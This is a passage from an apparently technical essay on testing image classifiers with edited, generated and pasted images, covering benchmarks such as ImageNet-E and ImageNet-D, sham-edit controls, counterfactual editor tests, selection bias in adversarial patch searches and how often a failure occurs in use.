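The sham edit causes only a small drop, so most of each drop comes from the intended changes. Li and colleagues report a drop of 26.5 points for the ResNet-50 under "position", but this includes the effect of shrinking the animals, which they did first to make room to move them. Moving the animals adds only about 5 points.

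ImageNet-E and ImageNet-C also rank training methods differently. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures in altered artistic styles did better than an ordinary one on ImageNet-C, but its average drop on ImageNet-E was larger, at 17.0 points compared with 15.7.

Li and colleagues retrained a ResNet50 with random backgrounds behind some of the training objects. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet and from 83.7% to 85.0% on ImageNet-E. The model improved about as much on ordinary photographs as on the edited ones, so this is weak evidence that the retraining fixed a particular weakness with backgrounds.

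To build *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures from scratch. Their prompts, such as "a backpack in the wheat field", combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. The pictures were easy for a version of CLIP, which labelled about 94% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. The team then kept only pictures that four chosen models all got wrong, and 679 online workers helped to remove those that did not show the intended object, leaving 4,835 images.

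On the final set, a ResNet101 scored 12.6%, down from 67.7% on ImageNet. The drop does not mean that unusual backgrounds and materials defeat the network most of the time, because the set leaves out all the pictures that the four models could handle. The four models themselves must score zero on it by construction, and a ResNet101 is closely related to one of them. Zhang and colleagues provide a useful check, since they applied the same kind of filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs:

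| | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs the chosen models got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (a smaller version) | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

All three models did worse on the filtered photographs than on the filtered generated images. Mislabelled photographs may explain part of the gap, since such a filter would collect them, whereas people had checked the images in ImageNet-D. Still, filtering alone can produce scores this low.

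LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two vision-language models from 2023, also had an easier task than the classifiers. They chose between the correct name and the wrong name that CLIP scored highest, so guessing would score 50%. LLaVA's 49.7% is no better than guessing, while the smaller CLIP's 21.9% is far above chance because it had many more labels to choose from. Because of this difference in chance levels, comparing the raw accuracies doesn't show which kind of model is better.

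Some of the difficulty also comes from the generator's style. Fine-tuning a ResNet18 on generated pictures that the chosen models had classified correctly raised its accuracy from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D and from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet. Extra ImageNet photographs alone raised the ObjectNet figure to 24.8%. Fine-tuning on generated pictures therefore helped the network a little with real objects in unusual positions, but much more with other generated pictures.

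*PUG* (2023) renders three-dimensional objects and backgrounds in Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, so it needs neither cutting nor prompting. The label is certain because a short script places the object, and an experimenter can change one setting while keeping the others fixed, as the factorial experiments described earlier require. However, the method needs a three-dimensional model of every object, and a rendered picture may still differ from a photograph in ways that affect a classifier.

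### Whether attack images can rank models

The makers of ImageNet-D used four models to choose their images. Adversarial pivotal tuning uses one model to make them, which raises a sharper version of the same problem. In *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, Christensen and colleagues also tested other classifiers on the images made to fool PRIME-ResNet50 and on those made to fool FAN-ViT:

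| | Photographs | Images made against PRIME | Images made against FAN-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME-ResNet50 | 77.1% | *57.7%* | 60.1% |
| FAN-ViT | 83.6% | 70.9% | *62.0%* |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 60.9% | 59.7% |
| MAE (a vision transformer) | 87.0% | 73.8% | 62.3% |
| RegNet | 83.7% | 61.3% | 53.0% |
| data2vec | 83.5% | 70.6% | 61.6% |
| ResNeXt | 82.2% | 68.6% | 61.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 86.1% | 72.1% | 61.3% |

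*(Italics mark a classifier tested on images made to fool it.)*

FAN-ViT's 13-point lead over PRIME-ResNet50 in the second column of scores is not a fair measure of their difference in robustness, because the attack searched only for PRIME-ResNet50's errors. On the images made against FAN-ViT, the lead shrinks to 2 points. FAN-ViT is probably the more accurate of the two on images of this kind, since it leads even when it is the target. However, it also led by 6.5 points on the photographs, and its accuracy dropped more between the photographs and the images made against it, by 21.6 points compared with 17.0 for PRIME-ResNet50.

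One could instead compare each classifier on the images made against the other, where FAN-ViT scores 70.9% and PRIME-ResNet50 scores 60.1%. This removes the disadvantage of being the target, but the two sets of images differ in difficulty. The six classifiers that neither attack targeted average 67.9% on the images made against PRIME-ResNet50 and 59.9% on those made against FAN-ViT, so most of the 10.8-point gap comes from the images. Comparing each classifier on the images made to fool it (62.0% for FAN-ViT and 57.7% for PRIME-ResNet50) is fairer, provided that the search works equally well against both.

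Comparisons are clearest between classifiers that were not the target, scored on the same set of images. With 3,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. On the set made against PRIME-ResNet50, FAN-ViT and data2vec scored 70.9% and 70.6%, while RegNet scored 61.3%, although all three scored about the same on photographs. RegNet was also the worst on the images made against FAN-ViT, a transformer, which suggests that its low score is not just due to faults it may share with PRIME-ResNet50 because both are convolutional networks.

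On both sets, RegNet's average confidence in the right class (64.5% and 61.3%) is higher than its accuracy. No other classifier in the table shows this. It can happen because a classifier can give the right class a fair amount of confidence and still rank another class higher. But it could also come from an error in RegNet's accuracy figures, so its scores are worth checking before they are used.

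Attack images can also hide differences between models. MAE is more accurate than the ResNet-50 by 11.7 points on photographs and 12.9 points on the first set of attack images, but by only 2.6 points on the second. Perhaps the second attack, or the reconstruction itself, destroys information that every classifier needs.

The choice of attack can also change the size of a gap. Christensen and colleagues attacked PRIME-ResNet50 in three ways and tested the resulting images on a vision transformer and another RegNet, which had similar accuracy on photographs. Pivotal tuning fooled the transformer on 16.1% of images and the RegNet on 21.3%. A standard pixel attack fooled them on 13.6% and 35.2%, and a subtler one on 0.3% and 2.4%. The transformer did better under all three attacks, but the gap varied from 2 to 22 points. To rank models more fairly, one could make the images against several networks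 outside the comparison and include a set of plain reconstructions.

### Thirty-six models and six kinds of change

Zimmerli and colleagues avoided the problem of targeting by using changes that do not depend on any model. They tested 36 classifiers, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, under six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness
- a first set of semi-transparent geometric masks, modelled on the puzzles that websites use to detect bots
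- a second set of masks with adjustable polygons
- objects on artificial backgrounds, which the paper calls "COCO Objects"
- ImageNet-C
- ImageNet-R

Despite its name, "COCO Objects" uses photographs from ImageNet. A detector trained on COCO cut out the main object in each photograph, and the team pasted it, at its original size and position, onto a black background or one of two kinds of random pattern. After people checked the cut-outs, 2,055 images remained. The method resembles the earlier background swaps, except that these backgrounds depict nothing.

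The study measures each model by its attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{images labelled correctly before the change and wrongly after it}}{\text{images labelled correctly before the change}}$$

A model with low accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore not penalised twice. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the team estimated the rate from the relative loss of accuracy instead. Where they could also calculate the rate itself, the estimate was about 3 points too low on average.

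Looking at one factor at a time, the average success rate over the six kinds of change fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. But bigger models usually have more training data (the correlation is 0.59). Fitting both factors together gave

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10}(\text{training images}) - 12.53 \log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

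According to this fit, going from the smallest dataset in the study to 22 billion images lowers the success rate by only 2 points, while going from the smallest model to the largest lowers it by 27.

The formula summarises existing models that differ in many other ways, so it does not show what would happen if someone made a given model larger. For PaliGemma, the largest of the 36, it predicts a success rate of about 14%, but the actual average is 32%, perhaps because most of PaliGemma's parameters belong to a language model. Data can also matter even though the coefficient for the number of images is small, and which images a model is trained on may matter more than how many. Two BEiTv2 models of the same size differed only in whether they had extra fine-tuning on a larger version of ImageNet. The formula predicts a difference of about half a percentage point, but the average success rate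 was 20.1% with the extra data and 25.4% without it.

The six kinds of change agree only partly on which models are robust. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Calculating it from the published rates for all 36 models gives:

| Kinds of change | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C and the second set of masks | 0.87 |
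| ImageNet-C and artificial backgrounds | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-R and the second set of masks | 0.45 |
| ImageNet-R and artificial backgrounds | 0.44 |
| ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R | 0.24 |

The results on ImageNet-R differ from those on the other benchmarks. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that very large training sets already contain paintings and sketches, which would help models trained on web data on ImageNet-R but not necessarily on the other benchmarks. For example, the smaller SigLIP model had a success rate of 8.0% on ImageNet-R and 37.5% on ImageNet-C, while a BEiT model trained only on ImageNet data had rates of 36.6% and 18.9%, so neither model was more robust on both.

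The ranking of models can change even within one kind of test. With objects pasted onto a black background, SwinV2, a newer transformer, lost 8.1% of its correct answers and a ResNet50 lost 18.3%. On one of the random patterns, SwinV2 lost 36.4% and the ResNet50 lost 22.3%. The objects were the same, so which model ranked higher depended on the background.

This study also has real examples of what the invented networks A and B illustrate. Nine of the 36 models score between 85.0% and 87.2% on ImageNet's validation set, a narrow range given that about 12% of its labels are wrong. Under the second set of masks, they lose between 8% and 44% of their correct answers. Most of these errors are probably real, because six people choosing among ten classes still labelled 93% of images correctly under the strongest mask. DINOv2-B labelled 87% correctly, and an ordinary ResNet50 labelled 26% correctly.

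### Finding weak groups in existing photographs

A third approach runs the model on ordinary labelled photographs and looks for groups in which errors are unusually common. In *Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues represent each photograph by its CLIP embedding, then look for clusters of photographs with similar content, true labels and model predictions. They describe each cluster with the text whose CLIP embedding is closest to it.

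Jain, Lawrence and colleagues take a more direct approach in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022). For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate photographs the model got right from those it got wrong. This gives a failure direction in the same way that the face experiments gave a direction for make-up. A photograph's position along this direction indicates how strongly the photograph resembles the model's typical errors. Captions that lie far along it suggest what the errors have in common.

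Methods that group a network's errors have an important advantage over attacks, because they use real errors on real photographs, and one can count how often these occur. But they need enough errors to form groups. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a network with 80% accuracy gets about ten wrong in a typical class. Splitting ten errors into several groups leaves only a few in each, and a combination of features that is missing from the photographs cannot form a group.

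Domino and failure directions compare found photographs, so they show which features correlate with errors, not which cause them. A developer still needs edited images to test the cause. Both methods also depend on CLIP's representation. If CLIP gives two photographs nearly the same embedding, neither method can separate them by the difference that matters. Real photographs can, however, show how much an error found with generated images matters in practice, as in the check by Wiles and colleagues on jeeps in snow.

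### Cost, coverage and repeatability

| | Fixed benchmark | Search with constructed images | Weak groups in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Collecting and labelling the images once | A new search for each model, and people to check the results | Many labelled photographs, and a person to interpret the groups |
| Coverage | Common cases in the chosen set | Rare combinations, within what the tool can make | Errors that recur in the available photographs |
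| Repeatability | Same images, same score | Often different images on each run | Groups can change with the settings |
| Main use | Choosing between models | Suggesting a cause to test | Deciding which photographs to collect |

Even methods of the same type can need very different amounts of computing time. Pivotal tuning takes about five minutes per image, so a set of 3,000 images takes around 250 hours on a single machine, and attacking another classifier requires a new set. Zimmerli and colleagues used 322.5 hours of graphics-card time for their whole study, including all 36 models. ImageNet-E and ImageNet-D took a lot of effort to make, but they can be reused with little more.

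A benchmark gives repeatable scores because its images are fixed, but it therefore can't reveal faults that those images don't trigger. A filtered set such as ImageNet-A or ImageNet-D also stays tied to the models used to filter it. A search for faults can adapt to a new model, but two searches may report different faults, and failing to find a fault is weak evidence that there is none.

For a developer choosing between two finished models, a benchmark score is usually a better guide than constructed images, provided that the benchmark's images resemble those the model will be used on. The score helps little with fixing a model. An ImageNet score of 85% does not show which photographs to add to the training data, whereas the finding that a model mistakes bees near traffic lights for flies does. Once fresh images have confirmed such a failure, the developer can turn it into a small benchmark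 of several hundred bees, each in three versions: unedited, with a traffic light added, and with a sham edit. Running every new version of the model on this set would show whether the fault has returned. The developer would have to keep these images out of training, since a model could otherwise learn to recognise the pasted lights without improving at recognising bees.

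## When a failure on a constructed image is evidence of a real fault

The traffic light that changed a ResNet50's answer from "bee" to "fly" produced one error on one image. To conclude that the network has a fault, namely that it takes bees near traffic lights for flies, one has to accept five premises:

1. The original label still holds, so people still see a bee and see no fly.
2. The process that made the image did not cause the error.
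3. The traffic light caused the error, and not something else that changed with it.
4. The error recurs with other bees and other traffic lights.
5. Bees and traffic lights appear together where people use the model.

A network can have the fault even if it is never given such a picture in use, so the premise about use affects only whether the fault matters. Even if each of the five premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

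### Whether the original label still holds

An edit can hide the source class or add the target class, and in either case the model's new answer may be right. With SNAFUE, Casper and colleagues found that a cat in the picture can make the network label a photocopier as a "printer". Many office photocopiers can print, so "printer" is arguably correct with or without the cat. The cat's effect on the answer is still worth knowing about, but the change is not clearly an error.

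Pictures with two objects need two questions. If people may give only one label, they have to choose between the bee and the traffic light, just as the classifier does. One can instead ask them whether the picture shows a bee and, separately, whether it shows a fly. Their answers determine how to count the label "fly":

| | People see a fly | People see no fly |
|---|---|---|
| People see a bee | Acceptable | An error about bees |
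| People see no bee | Correct | Wrong, but uninformative about bees |

A patch that covers the whole bee would put the picture in the bottom right cell.

What the labellers know also matters. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated pictures with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style, had people mark each picture as "class", "partly class" or "not class". The class name appeared above the picture, and "partly class" included pictures that seemed to fit once the labeller knew the name. This is a reasonable way to remove bad pictures, but it probably overestimates how many people would recognise the object without help. In a blind test, the labellers do not know the intended class, the model's answer or which pictures have been edited. Mixing in untouched photographs shows how often the labellers make mistakes.

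*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a blind check of this sort. The researchers used a diffusion editor to remove one object from each photograph, then asked vision-language models the same question about both versions. Three blinded annotators judged 60 pairs. In 93.3% of their judgements the right object was gone, and in 86.1% the question still made sense. In one test, a model changed its answer on only 9.4% of the edited pictures. These rates come from different samples, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but edits that spoil the question are common enough to explain many of the changed answers. When the error rate is low, a high average approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the errors are real. It is safer to have people check every picture that counts as an error and discard the doubtful ones.

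### Whether the making of the image caused the error

Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, edit a small grid of numbers that an autoencoder produces by compressing the picture. A decoder then turns the edited grid back into a picture. A photograph that goes through this process comes back slightly different even if nobody asks for a change.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) measured how much useful information is lost. The researchers passed a subset of ImageNet through the autoencoders of three generators, trained a network on each set of reconstructions, and tested it on untouched photographs:

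| Training images | Accuracy, full images | Fine detail only | Coarse detail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 reconstructions | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL reconstructions | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Flux reconstructions | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Nearly all the damage is to fine detail. But a diagnostic does the reverse by taking a network trained on photographs and testing it on generated images. Two studies described earlier included more relevant controls, which were images reconstructed without edits. These did not lower a ResNet-50's accuracy in the LANCE study, and lowered it by 2 points in ImageNet-E. Reconstruction loss is therefore a small problem for ordinary ImageNet classes, but it could be a large one for a model that depends on fine texture, such as one used on medical scans.

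The decoder also leaves its own traces in an image. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that real photographs take on a generator's high-frequency patterns when they pass through its autoencoder, and that different autoencoders leave somewhat different patterns. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, used such traces to detect generated images, testing for the fact that an image that has already been through an autoencoder changes very little the second time. With the exact decoder, the test detected 94% to 100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion at a 5% false-alarm rate, but with nearly identical versions of the decoder it detected only 7% to 42%. A control image should therefore come from exactly the same version of the generator as the edited one.

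Networks can detect these traces even though people usually cannot see them. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes experiments in which 10,400 ImageNet photographs of bears and big cats were recreated with image generators. A network could tell the real pictures from the generated ones with very high confidence. Detectable traces do not necessarily cause wrong labels, however. In the same experiments, a model's error on generated pictures roughly indicated its error on photographs. But those models had trained only on generated pictures, so the result may not apply to a classifier trained only on photographs.

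*DILLEMA* (2025) tests vision models on pictures edited with a diffusion model, and addresses the objection that the models fail because the pictures look synthetic. It responds that people still recognised the labels in the vast majority of the pictures, but acknowledges that artefacts could cause some failures. The human check is good evidence that the labels are still correct, but weak evidence that artefacts didn't cause the failures, because people tend not to notice artefacts.

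Another simple check is to resize all the pictures, save them again as JPEGs, and see whether the failure remains. This treatment, or a mild blur, lowered the score of one of Pandey's detectors by 19 to 27 points, so it weakens the traces without removing them. The untouched photographs need the same treatment. In Pandey's tests, the detector led a rival by 4.4 points or trailed it by 9.7, depending only on how the photographs were matched in size to the generated images.

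### Cut edges and wrong lighting

Pasting leaves most of the photograph unchanged but adds a cut edge. To measure how such edges affect training, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, pasted pictures of groceries into indoor scenes, trained Faster R-CNN on the results, and tested it on real photographs of kitchens. Mean average precision was 65.9 with plain cut edges and 73.7 when each scene appeared several times with different kinds of blending. The detector trained on plain edges had evidently learned to detect the edges, which did not help on real photographs.

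This shows that a detector can pick up on cut edges, but not how often an edge misleads a detector trained on ordinary photographs. In the same study, Poisson blending, which smooths the edge and adjusts the lighting, gave only 58.4 when used alone, less than no blending at all. So it is safer to try several kinds of blending and check that the failure occurs with all of them than to choose the one that looks most natural.

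Mismatched lighting can make a model fail on a pasted object even when the object's edges do not. *Cut-and-Paste Object Insertion by Enabling Deep Image Prior for Reshading* (2020) reports that a program for outlining objects, which had not been trained on pasted images, often failed to outline a pasted object completely when its shading did not match the scene.

Researchers can also measure the traces of pasting directly. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) describes two checks for objects moved within a photograph. One measures how much the background has changed away from the object. The other compares the sharpness of the new outline with that of the old one:

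$$\text{relative seam strength} = \frac{\text{gradient energy around the pasted object}}{\text{gradient energy around the object in the original}}$$

A value near 1 means the seam is about as sharp as a natural outline. One can then drop the composites with the strongest seams and see whether the effect persists.

When swapping backgrounds lowers a model's accuracy, the new background's class may account for less than half of the drop. Xiao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, and it scored 19.9 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original photographs. Judging by their matched control, the background's class accounts for only 6 of those points.

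### Designing sham edits

With a sham edit as the control, the effect of a change is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{edit}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{sham})$$

The appropriate sham depends on how the image was made:

| Method | Sham edit | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting | A plain piece of the photograph that supplied the object, with the same outline, position and blending | The sham adds no object, and any object might distract the model |
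| Inversion | The same inversion and tuning without the fooling loss, ending equally far from the photograph | The two images may differ from the photograph in different places |
| Diffusion editing | The same editor and region, with an instruction to redraw what is there | The real edit may have more to invent |

When the edit pastes in an object, a plain piece taken from the object's own photograph has the same lighting and camera noise as the object. A second sham that pastes an unrelated object, such as a mailbox instead of the traffic light, would show whether any object has the same effect. When the edit replaces the background, a real scene may be a better fill than a flat colour. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), a study of how models search for objects in image collections, compared grey surroundings with surroundings taken from random COCO photographs, to avoid mistaking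 an effect of the grey fill for an effect of removing the context.

The study of object removal shows how much a sham edit can matter. The researchers gave the editor 500 photographs with the instruction to preserve the content, and compared the results with object removal on the same photographs. The vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B changed its answers as follows:

| | Sham edit | Object removed | Difference |
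|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers first, then explains | 3.6% | 9.4% | 5.8 points |
| Model reasons first, then answers | 8.0% | 13.8% | 5.8 points |

The difference supports the researchers' conclusion that editing artefacts alone do not explain the changes. But if the two effects add up, the sham accounts for 38% of the changes in the first row and 58% in the second. Without the sham, one would have attributed all of them to the missing object. Part of the 8.0% may arise because a tiny change in the picture can alter the model's reasoning. Running the model twice on the same untouched photograph would show how much its answers vary without any edit, unless its output is always identical.

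### Whether the named feature caused the error

A sham edit controls for the effects of the editing process, but not for entanglement, where changing one attribute also changes another. If an edit meant to add a beard also makes the face look older, the sham edit does neither, so comparing the two edits cannot show whether the beard or the apparent age affected the model.

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, adapted three tests from Pearl's theory of causality to check the editor itself. Let $F(x, a, a^*)$ be the picture an editor makes from a photograph $x$ with attributes $a$ when someone requests the attributes $a^*$. An ideal editor would meet three conditions:

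- Composition: $F(x, a, a) = x$. If the request changes nothing, the picture stays the same.
- Effectiveness: the new picture has exactly the attributes $a^*$. The requested attribute changes and the other listed ones do not.
- Reversibility: $F(F(x, a, a^*),\, a^*,\, a) = x$. Undoing the edit brings back the original picture.

Composition expresses the sham edit as an equation, in which setting an attribute to the value it already has leaves the image unchanged. Reversibility assumes that only one original could have led to the edited picture, which is often doubtful for photographs. For example, if an edit removes a pair of sunglasses, the edited picture doesn't show what colour they were.

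Real editors meet these conditions only approximately, so the team measured how far each one falls short. They used handwritten digits to which they had added colour, and requested changes of digit:

| Editor | Pixel distance after no change | Correct digit after the edit | Error in hue after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the original | 0 | 10.5% | 1.4 points |
| Draws a new digit and ignores the original | 19.0 | 97.1% | 1.3 points |
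| Encodes the original, then edits it | 6.0 | 98.7% | 1.3 points |
| The same, after training on digits whose colour depends on the digit | 9.2 | 97.1% | 10.7 points |

An editor that never changes anything is useless, but it scores perfectly on the tests of composition and reversibility. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) makes the same point and adds that one editor can be judged better than another only if it clearly does better on all three tests.

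In the last row, the premise about cause fails. The editor produced the requested digit 97% of the time but also changed the colour, which a check of the digit alone would have missed. If a classifier responded only to colour, an auditor using this editor would wrongly conclude that it responded to the digit, much as an auditor could mistake an effect of hair length for one of gender in the face audits. To break the link between digit and colour, the team used training data in which 1% of the digits had random colours and resampled it to balance the combinations. The error in hue then fell to 2.3 points.

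Monteiro and colleagues found a trade-off in editing photographs of faces between making the requested change and preserving the rest of the picture. Their editor represents a face with 42 groups of latent values. When it kept all 42 from the original, the pixel distance between the original and the output was 3.7 when no change was requested, and the score for producing the right smile was 0.85 out of 1. When it kept only eight, the smile score rose to 0.93, but the distance rose to 20.9. A more convincing smile may therefore come with a different face, which an audit would miss if it checked only whether the smile appeared.

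Later work applies the tests to diffusion models. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, and warn that text prompts alone often do not control an edit precisely enough. To measure how much an edit changes, they compare the edited picture with the picture the editor makes when asked for no change. This is better than comparing it with the photograph because both pictures have the same reconstruction loss. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter test, which compares the result of making several edits one after another with the result of making them all at once.

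Composition does not suit every editor. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits it as ill-defined for models that use classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt. This is presumably because guidance pushes the picture towards the requested attributes even when the picture already has them. For such an editor, the sham edit should use the same guidance strength as the real edit, and should not be expected to return the original picture.

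The tests have two further weaknesses. Measuring effectiveness usually requires another network, which may have learned the same false link as the editor. When Monteiro and colleagues trained their digit reader on the digits with linked colours, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Effectiveness also covers only the attributes someone has listed, so it would have missed the earrings that appeared when one of the face generators changed a man into a woman. Asking people to describe any differences they notice, without giving them a list, would help with both weaknesses.

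The corresponding control for pasted objects is to vary the parts of the feature separately, as in the test proposed earlier with drawings of traffic lights, loose coloured balls and dark boxes.

### Whether the error recurs on new images

Searches try many changes and keep the best, and the best is partly the luckiest. Suppose 300 patches each truly succeed on 20% of a class's images, and a search tests each of them on 50 images. A patch succeeds on 10 images on average, with a standard deviation of

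$$\sqrt{50 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 2.8$$

The chance that one patch succeeds on 18 images or more is only 0.6%. But with 300 independent patches, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0063)^{300} \approx 85\%$$

The best patch most often scores 18 of 50, or 36%, and averages about 37%. The ten best patches average about 33%. All ten have a true rate of 20%, the same as the other 290.

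Testing the winning patch on images that played no part in choosing it corrects this. On 50 new images, the patch would succeed on about 20% on average, but a single test of this size has a standard error of 5.7 points. Using 200 new images would halve that error.

The example uses SNAFUE's numbers, 300 photographs screened on 50 source images. Casper and colleagues also reported their success rates over 50 source images, and the validation set has only 50 images per class, so both steps must have used the same images. The paper describes no held-out set. The patches' random positions may have differed between screening and scoring, but that would remove only the luck that came from position.

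The results are still useful despite the inflation. If all 300 patches in a search had a true rate of 20%, the chance that any of them would reach 50% is less than one in a thousand, so most of the 3,451 patches above 50% must have true rates well above 20%. But if all 300 had a true rate of 35%, about six would reach 50% by luck, so some of the 3,451 would probably fall below 50% on new images. The comparison with photographs of the target class is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the team screened the photographs in the same proportion, so luck raised both figures.

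How much luck adds to the best patch's measured success rate depends on the search. Luck adds less when patches resemble one another, because similar patches tend to succeed on the same images. If 300 patches that each truly succeed on 20% of images behave like 30 independent ones, the best will appear to succeed on about 32%. Luck also matters less when patches really differ, since a patch that truly succeeds on 60% of images will usually score highest without it. Using more test images reduces the effect of luck too. Xiao and colleagues searched for the insect background that most often made a network answer "insect", and the best one worked on up to 52% of the other objects. Their test set has 3,600 non-insect objects. If they used all of them, luck in choosing among 450 insect backgrounds could add only about 2.5 points.

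A held-out set for SNAFUE could come from ImageNet's training photographs, which number over a thousand for a typical class. But the network was trained on those and may be harder to fool on them, so newly collected photographs would be better. The test needs new photographs of cats as well as envelopes, because new envelopes alone would test only the cat photographs already selected.

### Whether the combination occurs in use

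A fault that passes all these tests may still never affect anyone. A developer could reasonably ignore a failure that depends on an elephant being in a living room, because that is unlikely to happen in practice.

Search results are easy to misread because they often show that a failure is possible, not how often it happens. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network report the background's class. But a random background caused an error of any kind only 24% of the time in a network of the same kind. The gap was even wider when Casper and colleagues tried to make a network mistake clothing for traffic. Of their natural patches, 54% fooled the network on at least one source image, but only one in a thousand fooled it on at least half of the images.

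Frequency in use depends on two quantities, how often the combination occurs and how much it raises the error rate:

$$\text{extra errors} = N \times P(\text{combination}) \times \text{increase in error rate}$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures the model handles. Compare two invented cases:

| | App that names insects | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per year | 10 million | 10 million |
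| Share with the combination | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Increase in error rate | 70 points | 30 points |
| Extra errors per year | 70,000 | 30 |

*(Invented figures.)*

The app makes over 2,000 times as many extra errors, but the detector's fault is more urgent, because a wrong insect name does little harm and a missed pedestrian could die. Not every miss leads to a collision, since the car keeps taking pictures and may have other sensors, but the fault would be worth fixing even if only one of the 30 misses led to one.

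It is hard to show that a combination is rare enough to ignore. If somebody looks through $n$ random pictures from the place of use and never finds it, the true share could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. After 10,000 pictures without a single example, the combination might occur in 3 of every 10,000, which is 30 times the share assumed for the detector. Ruling out anything above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 pictures. When the possible harm is large, it may be cheaper to correct the fault than to prove that it is rare.

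These estimates also assume that the combination occurs by chance. But anyone who knows about the fault can put the object in view on purpose, as Casper's team did with their printed patches. The relevant question for a security camera or a content filter is therefore how easily someone could produce the combination.

Photographs of the real combination give a better estimate of the error rate than constructed images do, as the check on jeeps in snow showed. They also avoid doubts about how the image was made. For rare and dangerous combinations, such photographs may not exist, in which case a constructed image with a good sham edit is the best evidence available.

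### Premises and controls

| Premise | Main objection | Control | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original label still holds | The model's new answer may be correct | Blind labelling, with separate questions about the source and target classes | A photocopier labelled "printer" |
| The making of the image did not cause the error | Edges, lost detail or generator traces may mislead the model | A sham edit through the same process | A sham edit changed 8.0% of answers, and removing an object changed 13.8% |
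| The named feature caused the error | The edit may have changed something else | Composition, effectiveness and reversibility; varying the parts of the feature separately | An edit of a digit that also changed its colour |
| The error recurs on new images | The search may have kept the luckiest result | Held-out images and new examples of the feature | A 20% patch that appears to succeed on 36% |
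| The combination occurs in use | A possible failure may be very rare | Counts from the place of use, weighed against the harm | An elephant in a living room |
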